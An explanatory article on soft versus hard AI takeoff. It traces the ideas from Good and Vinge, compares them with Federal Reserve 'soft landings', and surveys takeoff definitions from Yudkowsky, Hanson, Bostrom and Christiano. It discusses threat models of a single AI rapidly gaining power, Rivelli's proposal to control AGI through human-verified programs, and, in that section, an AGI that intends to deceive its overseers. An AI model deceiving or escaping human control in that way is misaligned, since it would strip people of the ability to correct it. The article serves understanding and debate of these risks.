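# Soft landing and hard takeoff: two pictures of the transition to advanced AI

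## Background: AI that speeds up its own development

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) borrow two words from aviation to describe the transition to machines far more capable than people. A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability. It is "soft" if it lasts years and people can see it happening, and "hard" if it is abrupt. A *landing* is how the whole transition ends. It is "soft" if people come through unharmed and still in charge of their affairs, and "hard" if it ends in catastrophe, lasting loss of human control or severe social harm.

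"Hard takeoff" describes a fast start to the transition to advanced AI, and "soft landing" describes a safe end to it. People often treat the terms as opposites, but a transition can start fast and end safely, or start slowly and end in disaster.

The idea of an AI takeoff rests on feedback, in which AI might help to improve AI. Most technologies do not improve themselves in this way. A better jet engine, for example, does not design the next one. But designing AI is mental work, which is the kind of work AI does. If AI systems take over that work and do it well, each generation could help develop the next one sooner.

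### The main terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. A single such system could prepare a company's tax return, plan a chemistry experiment and learn an unfamiliar office job from the manual. Definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, applies the term to systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter standard, machines that outperform humans at every task. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines better than humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. People whose AGI forecasts differ by decades may only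 be using different definitions.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. The board game Go offers an example in one narrow field. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, business and military planning at once. Go also shows that AI progress need not stop at the human level, though a game with fixed rules and instant scoring is about the easiest setting in which to surpass it.

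*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Suppose a model discovers a change to the training procedure that lets its successor learn the same material with half the computing power. Its developer trains the successor that way and uses the computing power saved to make it more capable. The successor then finds the next such change sooner than the first model would have. If this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating, the result is an *intelligence explosion*.

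AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, distinguishes self-improvement from sudden progress. Self-improvement could be gradual, or at least start that way, and a hard takeoff could happen without it if ordinary work by human researchers produced a big enough jump in ability.

*Research compute* is the computing power that developers use to run experiments. A team with twenty ideas for a better training method usually cannot tell which ones work without testing them, so it trains a small model for each idea and compares the results. Each of these runs uses chips, and if the team doubles in size, it has twice as many ideas but the same number of chips. So compute may be a *bottleneck*, an input that nobody can speed up and that limits the pace of research, even after AI has taken over all the thinking. The AI developer Anthropic treats compute as one of the things the public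 should be able to track. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee the AI agents working on its systems.

### Steady doubling and shrinking doubling times

Much of the argument about takeoff depends on the difference between exponential and accelerating growth. A measure of AI ability that stands at 1 today and doubles every 12 months grows *exponentially*. The amounts added get larger, but the doubling time stays the same. Growth *accelerates*, in the sense used here, when the doubling time shrinks. The table gives the number of months until each doubling is complete, for steady doubling and for two accelerating cases.

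| Level reached | Every doubling takes 12 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 22.8 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 32.5 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 41.3 | 22.5 |
| 32 | 60 | 49.1 | 23.3 |

The last column never gets past month 24, because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on adds up to 24. If the pattern held, the measure would become infinite at that date, but a shortage, perhaps of chips, electricity or good ideas, would break the pattern first. The arithmetic still shows how little calendar time the later doublings need.

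After two years, the accelerating growth in the middle column is hard to tell from steady growth, with about 2.1 doublings against 2. After nine years, it has produced almost 22 doublings, a factor of more than three million, while steady growth has produced nine, a factor of 512. Someone watching the first few years could easily mistake the accelerating curve for the steady one. A takeoff can therefore be continuous, with no sudden jumps, and still eventually become very fast, as AISafety.info points out.

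A feedback loop does not guarantee the second or third kind of curve. Improvements may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the difficulty rises faster than the AI's research ability, doubling times lengthen even though the AI keeps improving itself.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might quickly overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) puts this remark near the beginning of a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing was describing machines that learn, and the British mathematician I. J. Good later proposed a specific mechanism, in which machines design other machines.

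An early version of this idea appears in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then reach the level of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before. He guessed the date would be 1978.

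The better-known statement came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

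Most of this follows from the definition, since a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity also beats human engineers at designing machines. What happens afterwards is an open question. Good assumed that the machines could keep finding better designs, but he did not estimate how quickly. He did think the first gap was small, in that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

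An editor's note printed with the 1962 essay had already suggested that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. This is an early form of the bottleneck objection, which Good did not answer in his 1965 argument.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, which is a reason to be careful with dates. But his error doesn't test the mechanism he described, because nobody built a machine that met his definition in that century.

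Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularize the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used the word for the point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive progress and existing models of the future stop working. His reasoning was close to Good's, but he added an analogy from biology. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die, while humans can simulate the test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could run such simulations much faster than humans would gain a similar advantage over them, and would produce still more intelligent machines on an even shorter time scale. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

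Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work that further improvement required. So for him, too, the outcome depended on whether machines could take over the work of designing machines.

Vinge listed four routes to the singularity, whereas most later writers tied it to AI alone. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence; people might become so closely linked to computers that the two together counted as superhuman; and biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. In 1962, Good had also considered a biological route, suggesting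 that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women.

This is why people apply the takeoff terms to advanced technology in general. When Vinge (2005) contrasted a soft takeoff lasting years with a hard one of perhaps under 100 hours, he meant the passage through the singularity by any of these routes. Another reason is that AI able to do research would not be limited to research on AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) starts from this idea and considers a century's worth of technological progress arriving within a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction.

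As of December 2026, AI models do much of the coding at the leading laboratories. At Google, they generated 75% of new code by April, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). AI models also do a growing share of the research. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of development there was about double that of a year earlier.

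### Start, speed and outcome

Vinge opened his 1993 essay by forecasting that within thirty years, technology would provide the means to create superhuman intelligence. He then wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He was making three claims, any one of which could be false while the other two were true. "Within thirty years" is about when the takeoff starts, "shortly after" is about how fast it goes, and the end of the human era is about how it turns out.

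Forecasters call the expected date of AGI's arrival a "timeline". Sarma and colleagues treat disagreement about timelines separately from disagreement about how fast AI will improve once AGI arrives. One person may expect AGI in two years and then a decade of gradual improvement, because experiments are slow and chips are scarce. That person has short timelines and expects a soft takeoff. Another may have long timelines but expect a hard takeoff, with AGI forty years away and superintelligence following within weeks. Neither view includes a prediction about whether the outcome will be good for people.

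Questions about the starting date, speed and outcome also call for different evidence. Trends in computing power and AI capabilities help estimate the starting date. Speed depends more on how strongly advances in AI accelerate further AI research, and on which inputs slow that research down. The outcome depends on whether the systems do what their developers intend, who controls them, and how companies and governments behave under pressure.

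A calm start to the transition is weak evidence about how it will end, but reassuring language makes it easy to confuse the two. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025), the chief executive of the AI developer OpenAI, wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that, so far at least, it was much less weird than one might have expected. Those remarks cover only the early part, but readers can easily take "gentle" in the title as a promise about the ending as well. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thanked Altman for publishing the essay but objected that it tried to persuade readers that all would be well when the default was that it would not. Altman did acknowledge some danger, noting that a small misalignment, a mismatch between what a system does and what people want from it, could do a great deal of harm when multiplied across hundreds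 of millions of users.

A slower takeoff may still lead to a better outcome, because it gives people more time to notice and correct problems. Vinge also linked speed to outcome in 2005, when he saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. However, using the word "soft" for both the takeoff and the landing is not evidence that one leads to the other.

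## What a soft landing is, in spaceflight, in central banking and in writing about AI

In spaceflight, a soft landing is a touchdown slow enough to leave the craft's equipment or crew unharmed. Dictionary.com's entry for *soft landing* gives this sense and dates the phrase to the early 1960s. The phrase must be slightly older, because Merriam-Webster's *Soft-land* dates the verb to 1958 and derives it from "soft landing".

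The Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on another world when it came down on the Moon on 3 February 1966. Luna 4 and 6 had missed the Moon, and Luna 5, 7 and 8 had crashed into it, according to Astronomy's *Feb. 3, 1966* (2026). Luna 9 fired its retrorockets about 75 kilometres up, cutting its speed from 2.6 kilometres per second to about 25 metres per second in less than 50 seconds.

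The Conversation's *The forgotten moon landing that paved the way for today's space adventures* (2016) lists what a soft landing requires: a precisely known trajectory, a sensor for height, an engine that can restart, and parachutes or inflatable bags to cushion the final impact. The ground must also be firm enough to support the lander. Before Luna 9, people worried that astronauts would sink into thick dust, and nobody could rule that out until something heavy had landed on the Moon. By the article's standard, a landing succeeds if the equipment still works afterwards, as Luna 9's did when it sent back the first pictures from the Moon's surface.

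### How economists took over the phrase

In economics, a soft landing is a slowdown that lowers inflation without a recession. A central bank raises interest rates, borrowing becomes more expensive, people and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. If the bank raises rates too much, output shrinks and people lose their jobs, which is a hard landing.

Accounts differ on where economists got the phrase. Levin (2022), in *What the phrase "soft landing" says about how we view the economy*, interviewed the linguist Ben Zimmer, who traces it to the space race. Zimmer thinks Americans had heard so much about Moon landings that the term was already familiar when Treasury Secretary George Shultz applied it to the economy in 1973. But in an earlier column, Visual Thesaurus' *Happy Landings on the "Glide Path"*, Zimmer had started from aeroplanes. In June 1973 Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal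 Reserve (the "Fed", the US central bank), talked of guiding the economy into a glide path, the line an aircraft follows as it comes in to land. Two months later the journalist Leonard Silk wrote that keeping to the right glide path for a soft landing would take "strong nerves and quick reflexes".

Other remarks from that year also suggest aeroplanes. *The Economic Outlook* (Liebling, 1973), a speech given by a Treasury official on 31 May, had the subtitle "Smooth Landing or Recession?" *Defining "Soft Landing"* (2006), a post on the blog Paper Money, reports a search of newspaper archives that found almost no economic use of "soft landing" before the late summer of 1973. The earliest example it quotes is from 5 August, almost three weeks before Shultz's remark, when Roy Ash, President Nixon's budget director, spoke of actions to "pilot the economy into a soft landing". Lunar modules had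 pilots too, so Ash could have had either aeroplanes or spacecraft in mind. Perhaps economists already compared managing the economy to flying a plane, and borrowed a familiar name for the ending they wanted from the space programme.

Shultz's own forecast was wrong. In late August 1973 he told a meeting of bankers that there was a "good possibility" of a "reasonably soft landing" at 4% growth, half the rate of the previous winter. A recession began that December. Output eventually fell by 2.7%, and inflation climbed to 12 or 13%. The Princeton economist Alan Blinder explained the causes in a 2022 webinar, *Alan Blinder on Landings Hard and Soft*. Crop failures had pushed up food prices, the government had stimulated the economy before the 1972 election, and price controls had held back some of the resulting inflation until officials lifted them. The oil exporters' cartel OPEC also raised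 prices in the autumn of 1973, after Shultz had spoken.

The Fed's famous success came two decades later. In early 1994 inflation was only 2.8%, but unemployment was falling quickly and the Fed decided not to wait. Brookings' *What is a soft landing?* describes how the Fed raised its main interest rate from 3% to 6%, then began cutting once the economy had softened more than necessary. Growth dropped from 4.4% over 1994 to an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 1995, then picked up. Inflation stayed near 3% and there was no recession. Blinder, who was the Fed's vice chair at the time, said, "We steered the economy very expertly, but in addition, we were lucky" (quoted in Englund Macro's *Odds of the Fed reducing inflation without a recession have improved, but*, 2023).

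### Blinder's eleven landings

Blinder (2023), in *Landings, Soft and Hard*, examines eleven episodes since 1965 in which the Fed raised rates. He argues that its record is better than the conventional view, which counts 1994–95 as its only soft landing in sixty years. The figures below come from the slides for his webinar of the same title (Blinder, 2022), and the verdicts combine his comments there with the classification in the 2023 study.

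| Rates rose | Rise in percentage points | Fall in output afterwards | Blinder's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–66 | 1.75 | none | Soft, with a marked slowdown |
| 1967–69 | 5.4 | 0.6% | Soft enough, with a mild recession |
| 1972–74 | 9.6 | 2.7% | Hard, and never meant to be soft |
| 1977–80 | 13 | 2.2% | Hard, and never meant to be soft |
| 1980–81 | 10 | 2.1% | Hard, and never meant to be soft |
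| 1983–84 | 3.15 | none | Soft, if it was a tightening at all |
| 1988–89 | 3.25 | 1.4% | Would have been soft but for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait |
| 1994–95 | 3.1 | none | The "perfect soft landing" |
| 1999–2000 | 1.9 | 0.1% | Close to soft, a "recessionette" |
| 2004–06 | 4.25 | 3.8% | Hard, because of the financial crash |
| 2015–19 | 2.25 | 10.1% | Hard, because of the pandemic |

How many of these count as soft depends on the test. If a soft landing means no recession at all, there are three. Blinder's published count is five, the number of episodes in which output fell by less than 1% or not at all. McGeever (2023), in *The Fed and a soft landing?*, and Brookings both report a looser rule, under which a landing also qualifies if no recession starts for at least a year after the rate rises end. Taken literally, that rule would add 1988–89, 2004–06 and 2015–19, whose recessions began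 16, 19 and 14 months later, bringing the count to eight. The economist Scott Sumner requires a full recovery in the labour market followed by at least three years of continued growth with low inflation. By that standard, the United States has never had a soft landing (Sumner 2023, *We've never had a soft landing*).

In the 2022 webinar, Blinder counted seven soft landings because he included 1988–89 and 2004–06 as "pretty soft". After the second of these, output fell by 3.8% in the worst financial crisis for decades. He reasoned that the crash, not interest rates, caused that recession. This is a reasonable way to grade the Fed, but judged by how people fared, the landing was hard.

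The same three episodes show how much luck matters. The Fed's rate rises of 1988–89, 2004–06 and 2015–19 were all going tolerably well until a war, a banking collapse and a virus, respectively, hit the economy. According to the abstract of Blinder's study, a soft landing requires both skill in managing monetary policy and "the absence of adverse external shocks". For a wider set of countries, McGeever cites a Bank for International Settlements study in which 41 of 70 tightening cycles across 25 economies ended in a recession within three years of the interest-rate peak.

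Economists have also struggled to tell which kind of landing they were in. Just before the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007, many on Wall Street announced that a soft landing was near, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Why a soft landing could prove elusive* (2023). Blinder recalls that in 2007 and early 2008, "it looked pretty soft, and then it looked really hard."

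### What the metaphor takes for granted

The phrase "soft landing" implies that there is a pilot. Vincent Reinhart, an economist who worked at the Fed in the 1990s, dislikes it for this reason. He told Levin that it suggests "more control of the economy than a central bank really has", and that a more accurate picture would be someone trying to land a jet on an aircraft carrier in a storm.

A pilot also needs controls that act in time. Interest rates take six months to two years to affect the economy, so the Fed has to act on a forecast. That forecast depends on economic data, much as a pilot depends on instruments, and the data can mislead. The recession of 2001 shows up in quarterly figures but not in annual ones.

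A central bank may also misjudge where the surface is. In 1995 most economists thought that unemployment could not go much below 5.5% without setting off inflation. Later in the decade it went much lower without doing so, and Blinder now thinks the Fed could have given the economy more room. The surface was lower than the Fed believed, though in this case the mistake did little harm.

Finally, whether a landing was soft depends on how one measures the damage afterwards. Blinder goes by output. By that measure the landing of 1999–2000 was soft, but it was much less soft for workers, because jobs kept disappearing after output had recovered. Markus Brunnermeier, who hosted the webinar, added that a soft landing for the United States could be a hard one for poorer countries if investors pulled their money out.

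### Rivelli's soft landing: programs that people can check

The philosopher Luca Rivelli applies the phrase to AI in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (2025). Surgeons follow checklists and air traffic controllers follow protocols because human judgement is unreliable under stress. Large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are also unreliable, because they choose each word by sampling from a range of likely ones and sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Rivelli argues that it would be paradoxical to transfer control of critical systems from one erratic decision-maker to another.

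He proposes "mediated control" instead. If an AGI had direct control of a city's electricity grid, for example, it would monitor the grid and decide from minute to minute which power stations to run. Under mediated control, the AGI would write a program for running the grid, with fixed rules that always give the same output for the same input. Engineers would test the program, and an elected body or even voters in a referendum would decide whether to use it. An ordinary computer would then run the program, so the AGI would never operate the grid itself.

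Rivelli's conditions are that the AGI must write code in separate modules that people can test one at a time, and must explain the reasoning behind each. For the most critical parts he wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. He also wants monitoring while the program runs, because even some simple programs behave in ways nobody can predict without running them.

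The proposal is attractive because people can take their time inspecting a finished program, and its rules stay the same. But those rules can be consistently wrong. A proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and somebody still has to write a specification that captures what people want from a power grid. That may be impossible for something like climate policy or the world economy, and Rivelli concedes that this is a serious objection. He also accepts that no framework can guarantee safety against a sufficiently capable AGI that intends to deceive, but he argues that an AGI confined to writing programs, and trained mainly on science and engineering, would have fewer opportunities to do so.

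Another difficulty is that testing, review and a public vote might take months or years for a single system. In a soft takeoff, people could perhaps wait that long. In a hard takeoff, anyone who waited would be running last year's program against rivals who had handed control straight to the newest AGI. So Rivelli's soft landing, though defined by its outcome, also depends on the speed of the takeoff.

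### Altman's gentle takeoff and Mowshowitz's reply

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the takeoff had begun and felt mild, but he thinks progress could still be fast. He thinks the least likely part of the work, the scientific insight behind models such as GPT-4 and o3, is already done. He calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and expects the pace of progress to be very different if AI can do a decade's research in a year, or in a month. He also describes two other feedback loops. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build the factories that make more robots.

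Altman has two main reasons for thinking that this will still feel manageable. The first is that people adapt quickly. Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon asks when it will write a beautiful novel. People found new kinds of work after the industrial revolution, and he expects them to do so again, in a world rich enough to try policies it could never afford before. The second is that people live through exponential progress bit by bit. It "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he writes, but it is one smooth curve.

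Mowshowitz accepts for the sake of argument that the takeoff has started, but replies that its mildness is then the "calm before the storm", or simply "how exponentials work". In his view, the world becomes strange when superintelligence is built, not when people are close to building it.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If AI ability doubles every year, it was one thirty-second of today's level five years ago and will be thirty-two times today's level five years from now. The same ratios hold in every year, early or late, so the past always looks flat, the future always looks steep, and nobody can tell from this how far along the curve they are. Altman's own description of the curve therefore undercuts the comfort he draws from it. But it doesn't show that the transition will turn rough, since one that stayed mild to the end would also have started mildly.

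The disagreement about adaptation matters more. Mowshowitz points out that people can't adapt to things that kill them or take away the resources they need to live. He also rejects the comparison with the industrial revolution, because its machines took over some tasks and people moved to others, whereas a system better at everything would do the new jobs as well. He gives the example of chess, where a human and a computer together could still beat a computer alone for a short period after computers overtook the best players, until the human stopped adding anything.

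Altman's best answer is that people care about other people and "don't care very much about machines". Some work may stay human because customers want a human to do it. Mowshowitz allows for this, since chess fans still pay attention to human players. But neither of them estimates how much work this would cover, and the argument about jobs depends largely on that amount.

Altman says that the safety problems need solving and proposes two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any one person, company or country. Mowshowitz objects that the first step gives no method for reaching its goal. He also finds the two steps hard to reconcile, because if everyone has a superintelligence and broad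 freedom to use it, it is unclear who would make sure that all these systems act on what people collectively want. Altman leaves that to society, which he hopes will start discussing the limits soon. Even for a short essay, this says too little about a problem that must be solved for the transition to end gently.

### Who is flying, and over what ground

The Fed is one institution with one main interest rate to set, and nobody has comparable control over AI. Several companies, including the one Altman runs, are competing to build it, and several governments want to have it first. Rivelli would give the decisions to each country's political institutions, but that does not help if one country insists on checkable programs and its rival doesn't. Unlike aircraft, AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, so some control over the transition is passing to the systems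 themselves. Mowshowitz asks what "society" means once the most capable minds in it are AIs.

Controls for AI exist, and proposals to limit the pace of development would add more. Whether they can work in time depends on the takeoff. Suppose a measure takes a year to have any effect, which is within the normal range for interest rates. If AI ability doubles every twelve months, it will have doubled by the time the measure starts to work. But if doubling times keep halving, as in the last column of the earlier table, a measure adopted right after the first doubling won't take effect until all the others have happened. Blinder's advice for interest rates was to start early to avoid having to slam on the brakes. That advice matters even more for AI, and it is harder to follow when the early part of the takeoff feels so calm.

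People tracking AI progress also have worse data than the Fed. Government statisticians publish figures for output and jobs on a fixed schedule, and an independent committee dates the recessions, but much of the information about how fast AI research is moving is held inside the companies doing it. Altman's remark that things are less weird than one might have expected reflects how people feel about the systems they have now, and is little help in judging how far along the transition is.

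Nobody has been through a transition to advanced AI before. Nobody had soft-landed on the Moon before Luna 9 either, but the Soviet engineers had crashed three probes in the previous year and could build another each time. The Fed has attempted eleven soft landings since 1965, and the economy survived all of them. Altman is counting on something similar when he predicts that people will make plenty of mistakes and then "learn and adapt". He is probably right about many failures, because people can still fix a chatbot that gives bad advice or a program that crashes a website. But the argument fails for any mistake that takes away people's ability to correct mistakes, and if AI can cause one of those, people may have no chance to practice first.

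How soft a landing is also depends on whose damage counts. Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away" while the world gets much richer. That would be a very soft landing by Blinder's measure, which is output. It might be a hard one for the people in those jobs, depending on who received the new wealth. Mowshowitz is fairly hopeful that a very rich world would choose to treat its less fortunate members well, but he adds that nothing would force it to.

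Whether a landing seems soft also depends on when someone judges it. In 2006, many people thought the Fed's rate cuts after the dot-com crash had achieved another soft landing. The blog Paper Money argued that the cuts had fuelled a larger bubble in housing, and the financial crisis came soon afterwards. An aircraft stops when it lands, but AI would go on improving, so there would be no obvious point at which to assess the damage. Anyone calling the transition soft would have to say how long people must have stayed safe and in charge for it to count.

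## How soft takeoff and hard takeoff are defined

Without a clear end point, it is also hard to say how long a takeoff lasts. In his 2005 talk, Vinge said that in a soft takeoff the complete transition takes years, and even its exact beginning and end may be "a matter of debate". He said a hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes "without obvious precursors".

Vinge's fictional example of a soft takeoff was Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), which follows one family for generations as machine intelligence spreads through the solar system. He listed it alongside non-fiction books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), in which a biologist makes his own blood cells intelligent and loses control of them.

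Vinge compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. He imagined one starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or at the climax of an arms race. His definition combines speed with surprise, but the two need not occur together, since a volcano can rumble for months before erupting in an afternoon. A three-month takeoff fits neither of his two definitions, because it takes much longer than 100 hours but doesn't take years.

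### One machine or the whole economy

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in a series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", or "FOOM" for short. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "local" he meant that the increase would happen in one AI system, which would become far smarter than anything else around. That system could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

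Hanson expected very fast growth too. He guessed that the world economy would eventually double every week to month. At today's growth of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than twenty years. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. But Hanson thought many AIs and firms would share in this growth, so no single project would outgrow the rest of the world. Matthew Barnett, who collected the competing terms in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), points out that calling Hanson's view slow would be wrong.

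The debate also showed that the length of a takeoff depends on where you start measuring. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's scenario as a single AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world in roughly a week, which he put at more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or about sixty doublings. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right for one week. He expected it to take some number of years to get the AI to a critical point. From there it would improve by another two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, and then by more after that. So the same takeoff might last years if measured from when people begin improving the AI, but only weeks if measured from the critical point.

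The next day Yudkowsky wrote that his argument did not require a FOOM to happen in a week, and that two years would be fast enough. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". So he was willing to accept a much slower takeoff, as long as it stayed inside one project.

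### Clock time and economic growth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced most of this vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Barnett, Bostrom measures a takeoff by the time it takes to go from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined.

- A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.
- A moderate takeoff takes months or years.
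- A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days.

Bostrom's definition of takeoff ends at a higher level of capability than superintelligence in the usual sense, which only requires AI to far exceed the best individual humans. A takeoff therefore lasts longer under his definition than under one that ends with the first superintelligent system.

Other writers classify the same timescales differently. *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who in 2014 expected AI to take a few years to go from slightly below human level to massively above it. He called this a "semi-hard takeoff", while Vinge would call it soft and Bostrom would call it moderate. The *AI Takeoff* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades and a hard takeoff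 as one that lasts minutes, days or months. A six-month takeoff is hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, sees a problem with using "AGI" and "superintelligence" as the start and end points of takeoff. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she calls both terms very slippery. She finds that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version in mind. They therefore date the start of takeoff earlier, which makes the takeoff they predict look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

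One way around this is to measure AI's effects on the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a test in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in defending gradual takeoff. Christiano's test uses world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, there should be an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast.

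Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. So in a slow takeoff, the world economy would grow at about six times its present rate for several years before growth sped up further. The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because output normally doubles over a four-year period that contains a one-year doubling.

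Christiano's "slow" covers some very large changes, including the industrial revolution. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make each calendar year. In the fast takeoff she describes, AI software improves enormously within months while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive within months, weeks or even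 days. In the slow takeoff, AI cannot improve that quickly until machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and running factories. Physical technology starts to speed up earlier and does so more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

### Duration, continuity, concentration and warning

One of the four things these definitions measure is *duration*, the time from start to finish, which is the only one Bostrom uses. Barnett describes a proposal by the researcher Tobias Baumann to count economic or political time as well as clock time. A two-year takeoff may leave a software company plenty of time to change its product but a parliament too little time to pass a law. Baumann also proposes tracking the share of economic activity that comes from AI systems acting on their own. This avoids having to name a moment when AI reaches "human level", which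 it will probably do in some fields long before others.

*Continuity* concerns whether progress follows its earlier trend or jumps. Barnett uses a measure from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If batteries have been storing 5% more energy each year and a new one stores 63% more than the last, that is a jump of ten years. A continuous takeoff has no large jumps, even if progress becomes very fast.

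The measure depends on which trend people extend. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so someone in 1800 who extended the previous hundred years would have badly underestimated what came next. Whether the industrial revolution was a break in the trend depends on how far back the trend goes. Any judgement about AI will have the same problem, since forecasters can extend the last two years of progress or the last twenty.

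*Concentration* is about how many projects take part. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over this, and other writers have since called it individual versus collective takeoff, or unipolar versus multipolar. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose view Barnett summarises, thinks of it as a scale that runs from the whole world working to improve an AI system to a single system improving only itself, with hardly any outside help. Most AI development falls in between, since even a secretive company uses chips, software and ideas that others produced.

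*Warning* is the notice people get before the fastest part of a takeoff begins. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff*, from the 2008 debate, took the term to mean "foom without warning". Yudkowsky expected the fastest part to begin once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a textbook on it. The reader thought people might have years or decades of notice while they waited for such an AI. By the reader's definition, even a takeoff that lasted a week would not be hard if everyone had seen it coming.

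Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a mixed case, in which AI improves gradually until it is somewhat below human level and then improves rapidly. The page quotes Drexler, who thinks any fast takeoff would probably happen in a world "already far up the slope" of a slow one. By then, weaker AI would have given governments and companies plenty of reason to pay attention. The page therefore suggests describing what happens before the takeoff separately from its speed, and raises the possibility that Christiano and Yudkowsky don't disagree about the speed at all.

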